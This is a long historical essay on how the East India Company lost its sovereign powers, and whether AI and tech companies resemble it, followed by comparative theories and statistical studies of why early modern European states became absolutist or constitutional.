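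Srivastava adds that the directors came to see their own authority differently. She read the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. In 1698, when Parliament was considering a rival company, the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the dispute of 1772–73 they spoke only of rights, and told Parliament they would rather refuse the rescue loan than accept its terms. She thinks they had come to see the Company as sovereign in itself because it had conquered Bengal and negotiated treaties, and that Parliament reacted to this claim as well as to the Company's misrule.

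The records support the first half of this claim better than the second. Directors discussed the Company's sovereignty most often in 1773, the year of the first regulating act, so some of the bolder language may have been a response to Parliament's pressure rather than its cause. Lawyers defending a client also tend to speak of rights. Srivastava acknowledges that the directors still based their case on the charter.

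In India, Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, went further and maintained that the Company's sovereignty over Benares came from Mughal custom, not British law. When the House of Commons impeached him, Edmund Burke answered that no country had ever meant to delegate supreme power to a servant. The trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. It established no new control over the Company, but it made it much harder to claim publicly that the Company answered to nobody.

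The Company lost its army because its soldiers rebelled. In May 1857 Indian troops at Meerut mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces and loyal Indian regiments put it down, with enormous loss of Indian life, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's lands and forces to the Crown. Dalrymple attributes the transfer to the state having become aware of corporate greed. A simpler reason is that the Company had failed at its one remaining job, governing India. Many of its European soldiers objected to being transferred without being asked, and about 10,000 took their discharge. An 1833 settlement had guaranteed shareholders a yearly dividend of 10.5% out of Indian revenue, and they received it until the government bought them out in 1874.

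### How far AI companies resemble the Company

Dalrymple argues that the big technology firms are now about as powerful as the Company was at its height. In 2019 he called modern corporations "tame beasts" compared with the Company, according to History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study*. He changed his mind partly because of Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's army relied on it after Russia destroyed other communications, and in 2022 Musk declined to provide coverage near Crimea, which reportedly caused a Ukrainian naval drone attack to fail. Musk, a private owner, had made a decision about war on his own judgement, much as the Company's directors used to do.

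That example is strong, but it concerns satellites. Some of Dalrymple's other comparisons are weaker. He compares the stock market value of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, with Germany's annual output, but the first is the price of owning a company and the second is what a country produces in a year. He also compares SpaceX's share of everything launched into orbit, about three-quarters, with a similar share of trade between Europe and Asia that he attributes to the Company in the 1820s. Marcuzzi and Terzi warn that the data for that decade cover all British trade with Asia. The Company no longer had a monopoly on the Indian part, so its own share was probably lower.

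The political parallels are better. Both kinds of company bring their home government money and an advantage over foreign rivals, and both have spent heavily on influence. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that a government competing with other powers will hesitate to restrain its national champion, and that once it depends on one provider, reform tends to come only after a crisis. They write about SpaceX and mention AI only as a field where the same could happen. Britain's handling of the East India Company in 1773 and 1858 fits their argument well. Applied to AI, the argument would imply that a government worried about China may go easy on its AI companies for a long time, whatever it thinks of private power in principle.

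*The Invisible Charter*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies the analogy to countries that import AI and cannot audit, copy or refuse it. It describes a process in which technical reliance lets the supplier set norms and the importing country eventually loses its independence of judgement, and compares this with the Company's path from trade to government. On this reading, the country at risk is in the position of Bengal, not Britain. The history supports only part of the comparison. Dependence on the Company's trade did make Indian rulers and merchants easier to pressure, but the Company traded in Bengal for generations without governing it, and gained the taxes after winning battles.

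AI companies govern no territory and cannot tax. Their money comes from customers and investors who choose to pay, whereas the East India Company could send soldiers to a village that did not pay. This difference matters for the precedent because territory and tax revenue were most of what the Crown took over in 1858, along with an army that the revenue paid for.

The source of their power differs too. The Crown delegated the Company's original powers, and Parliament could threaten not to renew its charter. No government chartered AI companies to build frontier models, so a government would have to legislate a licence before it could threaten to withhold one. The state's aims may also differ. Dalrymple himself notes that Parliament stepped in to restrain the Company's violence. The Trump administration, by contrast, pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

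Britain could take 85 years to deal with the Company partly because the Company's army was on the other side of the world. Srivastava quotes an early nineteenth-century parliamentary complaint that so rich a body would endanger both liberty and "the stability of the state" if its wealth were not so remote. The leading American AI companies have their headquarters and many of their data centres inside the United States, so the US government has less reason to be patient than Parliament had and could reach them much more easily.

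## Comparisons between states: why some became absolutist and others constitutional

By 1750 most large European states had an army under central command and private war had become rare, but their governments still differed widely. The king of Prussia taxed and legislated without calling a general assembly, and the French Estates-General had not met since 1614. In Britain and the Dutch Republic, which also spent heavily on war, assemblies voted money for the armed forces every year. This is constitutionalism, rule in which law and a representative assembly limit the executive, above all over taxes and the army. A state could evidently disarm private rivals and end up with either kind of government. In Poland, which fits neither pattern, the assembly survived, the greatest nobles kept their own troops, and by 1795 neighbouring states had divided up the whole country.

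### Assemblies older than standing armies

Councils of nobles existed across Europe and Asia, but only European rulers added town representatives, creating parliaments. *War, Trade, and the Roots of Representative Governance* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2021) attributes this to two bargains. European kings had few tax collectors of their own, so they sold rights of government for money or service. Merchants wanted to govern their own towns, partly to keep out predatory lords. In 1074 the archbishop of Cologne seized a merchant's ship for his own use, and the merchant organised a revolt that led to a self-governing town.

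A town got its charter when it could pay the king's price. Trade increased what towns could pay, and war lowered the price because the king needed cash at once. Suppose a king wanted £1,000 for a charter in peacetime but would accept £600 when he had an army to pay. A town that could afford £800 would get its charter only in wartime.

Chartered towns often collected their own taxes, so a king who wanted extra money for a war had to negotiate with each of them. It was easier to summon them all to an assembly and negotiate once. Towns did not always welcome the summons, because they could present grievances at an assembly but usually had to accept a new tax.

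Other historians trace parliaments to the Catholic Church. Dincecco reviews two such books in *New Perspectives on State Formation*. Anna Grzymała-Busse argues that the Church developed ideas of consent, representation and majority decision that kings later borrowed. Jørgen Møller and Jonathan Stavnskær Doucette add that popes supported town self-government and parliaments to restrain secular rulers. Dincecco replies that medieval states under greater military pressure were also more likely to establish parliaments. These accounts seem compatible, because the Church could have provided the procedures while war gave kings a reason to use them.

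Parliaments with some control over extraordinary taxes were common in western Europe by the fifteenth century, when English lords still had their retinues and French lords their castles. Later limits on rulers were therefore often old claims that an assembly had managed to defend. This order of events gives little reason to hope that a government would grant new rights after gaining a monopoly on frontier AI.

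Some assemblies lost their claim to approve taxes very early. In 1439, with English troops occupying part of France, the Estates-General agreed to a large tax to reform the army. The French wanted the English gone so badly that they paid without insisting on conditions. Charles VII kept collecting the tax for the rest of his reign without summoning the Estates-General again, and in 1445 he used it to set up a standing army.

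### Four explanations

Otto Hintze, a German historian writing in the early twentieth century, explained the difference by geography and predicted absolutism where land war is a constant danger. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* summarises his reasoning. A state that faces frequent land wars needs a standing army, which its ruler can also use against his own subjects. A state protected by the sea can rely on a navy, but a navy is of little use for collecting taxes inland, so the ruler has to ask for money.

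*The Military Revolution and Political Change* (Downing 2020, first published in 1992) begins with the medieval constitutions that most of western Europe shared. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, armies became much larger and came to depend on artillery and long supply lines. Downing asks how much of the cost a government had to take from its own people. A rich country could pay without much strain. Others could live off plunder or foreign subsidies, or shelter behind mountains. Where a country could avoid drastic mobilisation, he writes, "conflict with the constitution was much lighter" (quoted in the magazine Chronicles).

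Tilly's later book *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explains the differences between states by who had the money. In regions with rich trading towns, rulers had to bargain with merchants, who could move or hide their wealth. In regions of large estates and few towns, rulers allied with landlords and used force. A third group of states, including both England and France, combined the two methods. Spruyt objects that a shortage of capital need not lead to coercion, since a ruler could in principle ally with the peasants against their landlords. A larger problem for this comparison is that England and France are in the same group, although England kept its national assembly and France stopped calling its own.

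Thomas Ertman (1997) separates two questions that other writers had tended to combine. One is whether an assembly limited the ruler. The other is whether officials owned their posts, as many French judges did, or held them as salaried employees. He calls the first kind of administration patrimonial and the second bureaucratic. The London Review of Books' *Birth of the Leviathan*, a review of his book, sets out the four resulting types of state in the eighteenth century:

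- Patrimonial absolutism, in France, Spain and Italy.
- Bureaucratic absolutism, in the German states and Denmark.
- Patrimonial constitutionalism, in Poland and Hungary.
- Bureaucratic constitutionalism, in Britain and Sweden.

Ertman explains the ruler's power by local government. In the lands of Charlemagne's former empire, the old counties had broken up and kings rebuilt local government from above. Clergy, nobles and townsmen there sat in separate chambers, which a king could easily divide. On the edges of the former empire, in England, Scandinavia, Poland and Hungary, counties kept governing themselves and sent representatives to assemblies that mixed the social orders. These assemblies were harder to suppress. (Hintze had noticed the same difference, so he had two theories of absolutism, one of them not about war.)

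Ertman explains the type of administration by when sustained military competition began. Rulers who faced it before about 1450 had few trained officials, so they relied on tax farmers, who paid for the right to collect a tax, and on men who treated office as property. Both groups later resisted reform. Rulers who first faced such competition later could hire university-trained lawyers.

By the timing rule, Britain should have had a patrimonial administration and Poland and Hungary bureaucratic ones, but the reverse happened. Ertman answers that England had a centralised administration two hundred years before it had a parliament, so Parliament could only reform it, while the Polish and Hungarian assemblies came first and could block one. Spruyt thinks this makes the theory somewhat circular, because it explains the exceptions by the strength of assemblies, which is part of what needs explaining.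 The complaint seems fair. The timing rule fails in three of the four constitutional states that Ertman classifies, and a rule that needs a separate explanation for so many cases does not explain much.

The table simplifies all four theories to show where they disagree.

| Theory | Main cause | Prussia | England | Dutch Republic | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintze | Exposure to land war | Absolutism | Assembly survives | Absolutism | Absolutism |
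| Downing | War costs that fall on the country's own people | Absolutism | Assembly survives | Assembly survives | Absolutism or conquest |
| Tilly | Landlords' coercion or merchants' capital | Absolutism | Unclear | Assembly survives | Landlords dominate, under a strong or weak king |
| Ertman | Local government and timing | Absolutism | Assembly survives | Left out | Assembly survives |
| Actual result | | Absolutism | Assembly survived | Assembly survived | Assembly survived until the partitions |

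### Prussia after 1653

Frederick William of the Hohenzollern family, later known as the Great Elector, inherited Brandenburg in 1640, during the Thirty Years' War. He also ruled the duchy of Prussia on the Baltic and Cleves on the Rhine, both separated from Brandenburg by other rulers' territory. Foreign armies had devastated Brandenburg, and he had only a few thousand soldiers.

In 1653 Frederick William, the Elector of Brandenburg, made an agreement with the Estates known as the Recess. The Estates granted him 530,000 thalers over six years. In return he confirmed the nobles' exemption from taxation, their exclusive right to buy noble estates, and their authority over their peasants. Where serfdom was customary, a peasant now had to prove that he was free. The nobles paid none of the money, so they must have thought it an excellent bargain, but the full assembly of Brandenburg never met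 again.

Two years later Sweden invaded Poland, and Frederick William joined the war. The Estates refused to pay for a war they thought had nothing to do with them. He used the troops funded under the Recess to collect the money anyway, and after the peace of 1660 he kept part of the army.

Frederick William's war commissars at first travelled with regiments and arranged their pay and supplies. They later assessed and collected the taxes that supported the army, and gradually took over the government of the towns. In the late 1660s the towns began to pay an excise, a tax on goods, which required no regular vote. The countryside paid a separate direct tax, so townsmen and nobles had less reason to resist together. In 1723 his grandson merged the commissariat with the management of the crown lands to form the General Directory, so Prussia's central administration grew directly out of its army.

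By 1740 the Prussian army had about 80,000 men, in a kingdom of a little over two million people, and took roughly five million of the seven million thalers the state spent each year. Hintze, Downing and Tilly would all expect this result. Downing thinks rulers in this position had little choice, since the alternative was "loss of sovereignty". In 1655, however, the Brandenburg Estates evidently saw the war as the Elector's own adventure.

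Frederick William's other territories help test these theories because they had the same ruler and were drawn into the same wars. In the duchy of Prussia, he imprisoned Hieronymus Roth, who led the opposition in Königsberg, from 1662 until Roth died in 1678. In Cleves, the Estates kept the right to meet and vote taxes. Cleves had stronger towns, and Dutch garrisons occupied several of its fortresses, which made coercion risky. War alone cannot explain this difference, but the strength of the towns, which Tilly emphasizes, can explain part of it.

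The Brandenburg nobles had no large private armies to lose, so Prussia was hardly a case of a ruler disarming warlords. The ruler took from them control over the common army's funding, but left them in charge of the peasants and made many of them army officers. Friedeburg (2010) notes that historians have abandoned the old story in which a coercive, tax-collecting state subdued reluctant elites, and the Recess is a good example of why.

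Rights in Prussia depended heavily on what the ruler wanted. When Louis XIV banned Protestant worship in 1685, Frederick William offered the Huguenots refuge and let them practise their religion. A general law code followed in 1794, but Prussia had no national parliament until the revolution of 1848. In the early 1860s that parliament refused to pay for an enlarged army. *Exporting the Revolution* quotes King Wilhelm I as saying in 1863 that anyone who cut the budget until government stopped was "only fit for a madhouse". His chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, collected taxes without an approved budget for four years. More than two centuries after the Recess, an elected assembly still could not control the army by withholding money.

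### England after 1688

England also experienced military rule. In April 1653, a few months before the Brandenburg Recess, Oliver Cromwell brought soldiers into the House of Commons and expelled its members. England had acquired an army that could coerce Parliament despite being protected by the sea. James II, who became king in 1685, built up a standing army of around 40,000 men without Parliament's approval, partly because growing trade had made his customs revenue unexpectedly large.

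James fell in 1688 when his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, invaded with a large army and many English officers changed sides. The Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to keep a standing army in England in peacetime, or to raise money for the crown, without Parliament's consent. It also said the king could not suspend laws and that Parliament should meet frequently. The bill presented most of this as a restatement of ancient rights. The ban on taxes without consent was old, but the clause on standing armies responded to the previous fifty years.

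Parliament enforced its control over the army through the Mutiny Acts. When a regiment mutinied at Ipswich in March 1689, English law gave officers no adequate way to punish mutiny or desertion in peacetime. The first Mutiny Act let them hold courts martial, but only for a few months. Parliament then renewed the power for about a year at a time, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would lose the legal basis for disciplining his army.

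The acts mattered less than their reputation suggests, because the army continued to exist when Parliament let them lapse from 1698 until early 1702. Money was the stronger control. After the peace of 1697, Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men and sent William's Dutch guards home, despite his bitter protests. The king still appointed officers and commanded the troops, but he could keep an army only with permission that Parliament could refuse to renew. Neither Weber's definition of the state nor Tilly's account of disarmament deals with this form of control.

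Britain also built a large state under these limits. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer showed that its government was far more bureaucratic than people had assumed. The number of full-time excise officers grew from about 1,200 in 1690 to about 4,900 in 1783. Government debt rose from roughly £17 million when war ended in 1697 to more than £240 million after the American war. In most years, between 75% and 85% of spending went on the armed forces or on debts from earlier wars, a share similar to Prussia's. According to the London Review of Books, Prussia's systems of taxation and credit were no match for Britain's, which weakens the idea that absolutism was the efficient way to pay for war.

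Brewer treated the excise mainly as a tax on goods made in Britain. Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (*Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, 2025) found in the revenue ledgers that officials also collected it in the ports, on goods such as tea and tobacco. Earlier figures implied that traded goods' share of revenue from taxes on goods fell from about 40% to about 30% over the eighteenth century. In the new series, it rises from about 40% to more than half by around 1800. By 1818, tea, tobacco, coffee, spices and sugar provided about half the revenue from traded goods, and Britain's navy and colonies supported much of that trade.

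This correction supports Downing's explanation only partly. Overseas trade gave the government more to tax without touching land or calling in soldiers, but British households presumably paid most of the tax when they bought tea. The constitution survived alongside heavy domestic taxation, which people tolerated better when their own Parliament had voted for it.

Britain also fought more wars than absolutist France between 1600 and 1850, 273 to 229 by Dal Bó and colleagues' count. The share of England's wars fought overseas rose from 39% in the seventeenth century to 65% after 1700. These numbers are consistent with Hintze's claim, which is about land war close to home, but not with a simple rule that war produces absolutism. *Political Regime Type and Warfare* (Blank, Dincecco and Zhukov, 2017) similarly found that early parliamentary states were more likely to fight than absolutist ones.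 Parliamentary government may have partly caused the wars, because lenders trusted debt that Parliament guaranteed, and a government with cheap credit could afford more of them.

The settlement of 1689 limited the king's power, but it protected the people Parliament represented much better than everyone else. The government's power to license printing lapsed in 1695, and an act of 1701 stopped future monarchs from dismissing judges at will. But the settlement gave the right to keep arms only to Protestants, and few adults could vote. In Ireland, after William's conquest, Protestant rulers passed laws that took arms, land and office from Catholics.

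### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch are the clearest problem for Hintze's argument. They fought Spain on land for most of the years from 1568 to 1648 and had one of the largest armies in Europe relative to their population. France invaded in 1672 and occupied three of their seven provinces. Yet the provinces kept their assemblies, called States, and sent delegates to a common States General. Each province had to consent to its share of the war budget.

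Downing and Tilly both use wealth to explain why the Dutch Republic stayed constitutional. The province of Holland alone paid nearly 60% of the common budget, and by the 1650s it could borrow at about 4%. Its merchants governed the towns that sent delegates to the States of Holland, so many of the people who lent the government money also decided how to spend it. Geography helped too. In 1672 the Dutch stopped the French advance by opening the dikes to flood a belt of land.

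The way the provinces paid their army also made it harder for one man to seize power. Each company of soldiers drew its pay from a particular province. The commander was normally a prince of the house of Orange, who was also stadtholder, a kind of provincial governor, in most provinces. After the peace of 1648, Holland wanted to save money and ordered companies on its payroll to disband. Stadtholder William II responded in 1650 by arresting six of Holland's leading politicians and sending troops to surprise Amsterdam. A postal courier saw them and warned the city, which closed its gates. Amsterdam still had to make concessions, but William died of smallpox that November, and Holland left his office vacant for more than twenty years.

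Wealth probably made Dutch constitutionalism possible, but the outcome in 1650 also depended on a courier warning Amsterdam of William II's attack and on William's death from smallpox later that year. The crisis of 1672 also shows the limits of wealth as an explanation. A frightened public turned on Holland's leading statesman, Johan de Witt, and a mob murdered him and his brother. William's son, William III, became stadtholder and purged many town governments. Sixteen years later he invaded England, where he accepted the Bill of Rights.

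The Dutch never built a central bureaucracy like the British excise. Holland used tax farmers to collect many taxes until riots in 1748 forced it to employ its own collectors. Debt eventually undid much of the Republic's advantage, and in 1715 the central treasury suspended payments for nine months. Dutch subjects enjoyed unusual religious tolerance and could publish books that were illegal elsewhere, but a small group of wealthy families held most offices.

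### Poland

Poland had stronger limits on its ruler than England did. The king could not imprison a noble without a court's judgment from the fifteenth century onward. From 1505 he could make no new law without the consent of the Sejm, the national assembly of nobles. From 1573 the nobles elected the king, and each new king had to promise in advance to respect their rights.

The Polish nobility also refused to let the Sejm decide by majority vote. In 1652 one member's objection ended a session without any laws, and others later used the precedent regularly. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm completed its business. The greatest magnates kept private forces, some of several thousand men. In 1717 the Sejm limited the common army to a nominal 24,000 men. Prussia, with a fraction of Poland's population, soon had more than three times as many soldiers.

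Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided what remained in 1795. Downing blames the nobles, whom he calls "perhaps the most irresponsible elite in all European history". Poland is the best case for the view that a state must subordinate private armed powers or perish, since it failed to do so and disappeared.

But private armies were probably a lesser problem than the lack of taxes. Disbanding the magnates' troops would not have let the king pay for an army the size of Prussia's without a Sejm able to vote money. Outsiders also worked to keep Poland weak. In 1768 Russia made itself guarantor of the constitution, including the veto held by every member of the Sejm. The Sejm later voted for an army of 100,000, and in May 1791 it abolished the veto, made the crown hereditary and strengthened the government. Russia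 invaded the following year with the support of some Polish magnates who wanted the old constitution back. Poland had therefore already begun to fix the weakness that historians usually blame for the partition when its neighbours completed it.

Poland also shows that an assembly's survival can mean little for people outside the nobility. Nobles were less than a tenth of the population, and most of the rest were peasants under their control. Peasants were serfs both in Prussia, which had an absolutist king, and in Poland, where the nobility was very free.

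### The Reformation and the crown

Besides war, the Reformation gave rulers an opportunity to weaken a rival to the crown. The Catholic Church owned a great deal of land and had its own courts, and in the sixteenth century Protestant rulers could seize its property. A recent article by Cappelen and Hariri, *Taking out the church, bringing in the state*, argues that this was difficult, so rulers were more likely to attempt it if they were already strong. It measures that strength with original data on who owned castles. It finds that the Reformation made rulers independent of society in the short run, which helped absolutism and held back economic development, but that its economic benefits outweighed the damage in the longer run. Their earlier working paper, *The Dark Side of the Reformation* (2022), argues that church wealth shifted the balance of power towards the ruler at the expense of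 parliaments.

This adds an important possibility to the theories about war. A ruler who gains a large new source of income from one defeated rival has less need to ask anyone else for money. But if strong rulers were the ones who chose the Reformation, they might have become absolutist without it.

Denmark is probably the most instructive case. After a civil war, the king took over the Church in 1536 and seized much of its land. Appel and Rasmussen's *Reformation and Power State, 1523–1660* describes how he became head of an independent Danish Church whose pastors were royal officials. But the nobility also gained, and remained the undisputed elite of the kingdom. Denmark became an absolute monarchy only in 1660, after a disastrous war with Sweden, when townsmen and clergy supported the king against the nobles. So if the Reformation caused Danish absolutism, it did so only after more than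 a century and with the help of a war.

England became constitutional instead. Henry VIII used acts of Parliament to dissolve the monasteries in the 1530s and take their land, but he and his successors soon sold most of it to pay for wars and other expenses. The buyers were largely the gentry who sat in Parliament. The elector of Brandenburg became a Protestant in 1539 but was still so deep in debt that the Estates took over his debts and gained control of taxes. France became absolutist while remaining Catholic. Confiscation seems to have freed a ruler from his assembly only where he kept the proceeds.

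### Few cases, and none of them isolated

Four theories compete to explain fewer than a dozen states, and almost any of them can be made to fit by adding another condition. Ertman adds the influence of parliaments, and Downing allows several ways for a country to escape the pressure of war. Historians also chose their cases knowing how each one ended. Prussia became the standard example of a state built by war because its army later became famous. The London Review of Books points out that war more often left governments with a mess of sold offices and tax farms, and that theorists long ignored Poland and Hungary.

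A state's classification also depends on the date chosen. Ertman counts Sweden as constitutional because he compares states in the later eighteenth century. Swedish kings ruled absolutely from 1680 to 1718, so a historian comparing states in 1700 would have grouped Sweden with absolutist Denmark. After 1718, the Swedish parliament dominated the government until a royal coup in 1772.

These states also affected one another. A Dutch army brought about the English settlement of 1689, a Swedish invasion of Poland gave the Great Elector the chance to tax without consent, and Prussia helped to destroy Poland. Later reformers copied what they thought the British had done, as *Exporting the Revolution* describes. If several countries adopted parliamentary budgets because Britain was winning wars, they are not independent evidence that similar conditions produce similar constitutions.

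Even a larger comparison may not show that one type of government was always better at building a strong state. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), using tax revenues from across Europe, found that war helped representative governments build stronger states in commercial economies and authoritarian ones in agrarian economies.

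## Statistical studies of war, castles and taxation

Researchers who want more than a dozen cases have to turn history into numbers. Most count wars, territory or tax revenue, which are easier to measure than a monopoly on force. The Copenhagen political scientists Christoffer Cappelen and Jacob Gerner Hariri tried to measure the monopoly itself, using the share of a country's castles that the crown controlled. They proposed this measure in *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State* (2022) and published the finished article, *The State and the Monopolization of Violence*, in *Comparative Political Studies* in July 2026.

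### Counting royal castles

According to their project page, Cappelen and Hariri built the measure from lists of castles in national registries. They drew a sample, recorded each castle's location and its owner in each year, and added up the castles within each kingdom or principality. If the crown controlled 30 of 120 sampled castles in a kingdom in 1450, the kingdom's score for that year would be 25%. The series runs from 1000 to 1700.

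The score was checked against historians' accounts of Denmark, Sweden and England, and it matched them well. The match is reassuring, but because the accounts were used to check the score, the data are not independent support for them.

Cappelen and Hariri regard private castles as a threat to any ruler who wanted to centralise power. They argue that rulers gradually monopolised force from the late Middle Ages onwards by banning new private castles and conquering or demolishing old ones. However, Desierto and Koyama found no upward trend in the same data for England, France and Castile between 1088 and 1500. Both accounts can be right if the change in these three kingdoms came after 1500, in the age of the Tudors and Richelieu.

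Desierto and Koyama mainly object that medieval castles were neither clearly private nor clearly royal. In France especially, a baron's overlord could demand the use of his castle in an emergency. Kings often entrusted their own castles to keepers who acted quite independently. A strong king might even lower his score on purpose by granting castles away. In the remote Auvergne, Philip Augustus gave one castle to the count in 1189, three to a local lord, four to the bishop of Clermont and five to the bishop of Le Puy. He needed loyal men to hold such places, but by the castle measure these thirteen grants made him weaker.

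This objection is convincing for the twelfth century but less so for the seventeenth, when kings were pulling down private fortresses. The measure has other problems in that later period. Desierto and Koyama's series counts castles held by the crown's representatives as royal. By that rule, Mérens was a royal castle in June 1638, when its garrison refused to open the gate to the king's officer. The royal share of castles can also rise without the king disarming anyone. Suppose he has 20 castles and his barons have 80, and half of the barons' castles fall into ruin because cannon have made them useless. If the count leaves out ruins, his share rises from 20% to 33%.

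Castles were also only one form of military power. The score measures who held fortified buildings, so it leaves out Sir Thomas Lovell's 1,365 retainers, the regiments that followed Condé, and Wallenstein's army. It is still the best number available for comparing many countries over seven centuries.

### War and the size of states

Tilly's claim that war made states has attracted much more statistical work. A basic difficulty is deciding which states to count. In a 1975 passage quoted in *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand, 2024), Tilly warned that most European attempts to build a state had failed and that only the successes were well documented. Conclusions drawn only from the states that lasted would suffer from survivorship bias.

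Suppose that 50 rulers fought constantly and 10 of their states survived, while 50 others avoided war and 30 of their states survived. If the 10 warlike survivors became the largest states, a historian who studied only the ten largest would find that all of them had fought constantly. He might conclude that war builds states, even though 40 of the 50 states that fought constantly were destroyed.

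Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, avoided this bias by mapping every European state he could identify between 1100 and 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it could tax, had its own executive, and was free of foreign occupation. This rule includes many tiny places, such as the city of Lübeck from 1226 and the separate counties created when two brothers divided Nassau.

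In Abramson's data, a few very large states account for the growth in the average state's area from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than modern Malta.

Larger states were also more likely to disappear. Abramson found that among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. He found no sign that this changed when armies became bigger and more expensive.

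His explanation is that before mass conscription, small, rich states could hire soldiers, which helped them hold out against large ones. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, nearly three times the estimated size of the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War. Fifteenth-century Venice had 60% more revenue than France.

Abramson thinks towns explain the size of states better than war does. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and compared the urban population of each square with the number of states in it. Squares with larger urban populations contained more states, but that could be because small states helped towns grow. To rule this out, he needed a factor that influenced the number of states only through its effect on towns.

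Abramson chose climate, measured by how close each square's temperature was to the best for growing cereals such as wheat, because land that produced more grain could feed more townspeople. Using only the differences in town size that climate could explain, he estimated that doubling a square's urban population added between about 0.4 and 0.9 of a state. The weakness of this method is that it assumes climate affected the number of states only through towns. Good harvests also enriched landlords and princes, who might have used the money to conquer their neighbours or resist them. Abramson calculated that his result would hold even if climate's direct effect were up to 36% as large as the effect he attributes to towns.

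In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues used Abramson's maps to test more directly whether a state that gained land had just fought the state that lost it. They matched borders from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. They then followed every pair of states in five-year steps, which gave them more than three million observations, and compared how much land changed hands between states that were fighting each other and between states that were not.

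Far more land changed hands through war than peacefully, and large states gained much more from war than small ones did. States that had already won land in war also tended to win more later. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by fighting, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war, and the Habsburgs owed much of their early growth to marriage.

States choose their wars, so this comparison cannot prove that war caused the growth. Cederman and colleagues accept that cause and effect are hard to isolate in the process as a whole. Their evidence that conquest led to further conquest also depends on the method. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero when they compared each state only with itself over time, but it remained strong in a similar test on pairs of states.

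Abramson reaches such different conclusions from Cederman and colleagues, using the same maps, partly because Abramson starts in 1100 and they start in 1490, as Tilly did. The larger reason is that Abramson counts every state equally, while they weight states by area. Their measure of concentration, the chance that two points picked at random from the map lie in the same state, rose from 9% in 1490 to 23% in 1790.

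If a continent with an area of 100 is divided equally among ten states, the median state has an area of 10, and two random points have a 10% chance of lying in the same state. If one state then grows to 73 while the other nine shrink to 3 each, the median falls to 3, but the chance rises to 54% because one state now covers most of the continent. Something similar happened in Europe, where many small states survived between the Low Countries and northern Italy while a few great powers took more of the rest.

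Cederman and colleagues confirm that large states were more likely to disappear overall, but find that in wartime mostly small states disappeared. Large states were more at risk in peacetime, when a state could still end, for instance because two ruling families united their lands.

War enlarged the states that became great powers, and Cederman and colleagues have the better evidence about how this happened. But small states did not have to grow to survive before 1790, a question on which Abramson's evidence is better. Their total number fell only from 263 to 215 in three centuries. The trend toward concentration also later reversed. In another historical atlas that Cederman and colleagues used, concentration stayed above 30% throughout the nineteenth century but had fallen to 17% after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

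### War and tax revenue

A state can become stronger without becoming larger if it collects more tax from the people it already rules. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) asked why war strengthened some states in this way and ruined others. Europe's major powers together collected 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 and about 4,400 tons in 1780. England's revenue grew 78-fold, while Venice's only doubled. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to 5% of it, although these figures imply that it grew nearly eightfold in absolute terms.

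In Gennaioli and Voth's model, each of two rulers decides whether to centralise tax collection. Centralising brings in more money, but the ruler must first overcome the local lords who control the taxes. If war comes, the winner takes the loser's future revenue. The rulers' choices depend on how much money matters in war.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose each ruler collects 10 in tax and could collect 20 by centralising, while his neighbour does not centralise.

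| Situation | Expected revenue without centralising | Expected revenue with centralising | Gain from centralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Cheap war, in which each side has an even chance | Half of 20 = 10 | Half of 30 = 15 | 5 |
| Costly war, which the richer side always wins | Half of 20 = 10 | 30 | 20 |

If overcoming the lords costs 8, the ruler will centralise in peacetime or when he expects a costly war, but not when he expects a cheap one, because he would then have an even chance of losing the new tax system to his enemy. Tilly's theory does not predict this. In a divided country, where overcoming the lords might cost 25, the ruler never centralises, and in a costly war he loses everything to a neighbour who has centralised.

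If the model is right, revenue should have begun to decide wars in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when larger armies and stronger fortresses made war more expensive. Gennaioli and Voth examined 374 battles and found that revenue mattered increasingly for victory during the seventeenth century. They also found that after that century, more unified countries raised more revenue, with unity measured by language, geography and the number of earlier states that had existed within a country's borders.

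The evidence on revenue comes from a small group of major powers, so a few countries may account for much of the pattern. The model also treats a country's internal divisions as fixed, which is a serious limitation here because a king who disarmed his nobles reduced those divisions and made it easier to centralise.

Some medieval wars may have strengthened governments even though war was still fairly cheap. Blaydes and Paik (2015), in *The Impact of Holy Land Crusades on State Formation*, found that areas which sent many crusaders became more stable and urban and developed stronger institutions, after accounting for differences in religiosity and economic development. But trade also grew in these areas, and crusaders fought far from home, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to war in general.

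Karaman and Pamuk compared tax revenue in twelve European states from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century (described in Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand 2019, an earlier version of *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*). War and urban economies were both associated with higher revenue. They also found that representative governments raised more revenue in commercial economies, as in Holland, and authoritarian governments raised more in agrarian economies, as in Prussia. However, twelve states is a very small sample for testing the combined effects of war, towns and constitutions.

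### Tax offices in the German lands

The most careful of these studies, by Cantoni and colleagues, is about accounting in 636 territories of the Holy Roman Empire, containing 2,382 cities, from 1400 to 1789. It includes territories that failed, so survivorship bias is much less of a problem than in histories of Prussia. In 39 of the territories, beginning with Württemberg in 1521, the ruler set up a Chamber, a permanent office of trained officials who kept central accounts of his income.

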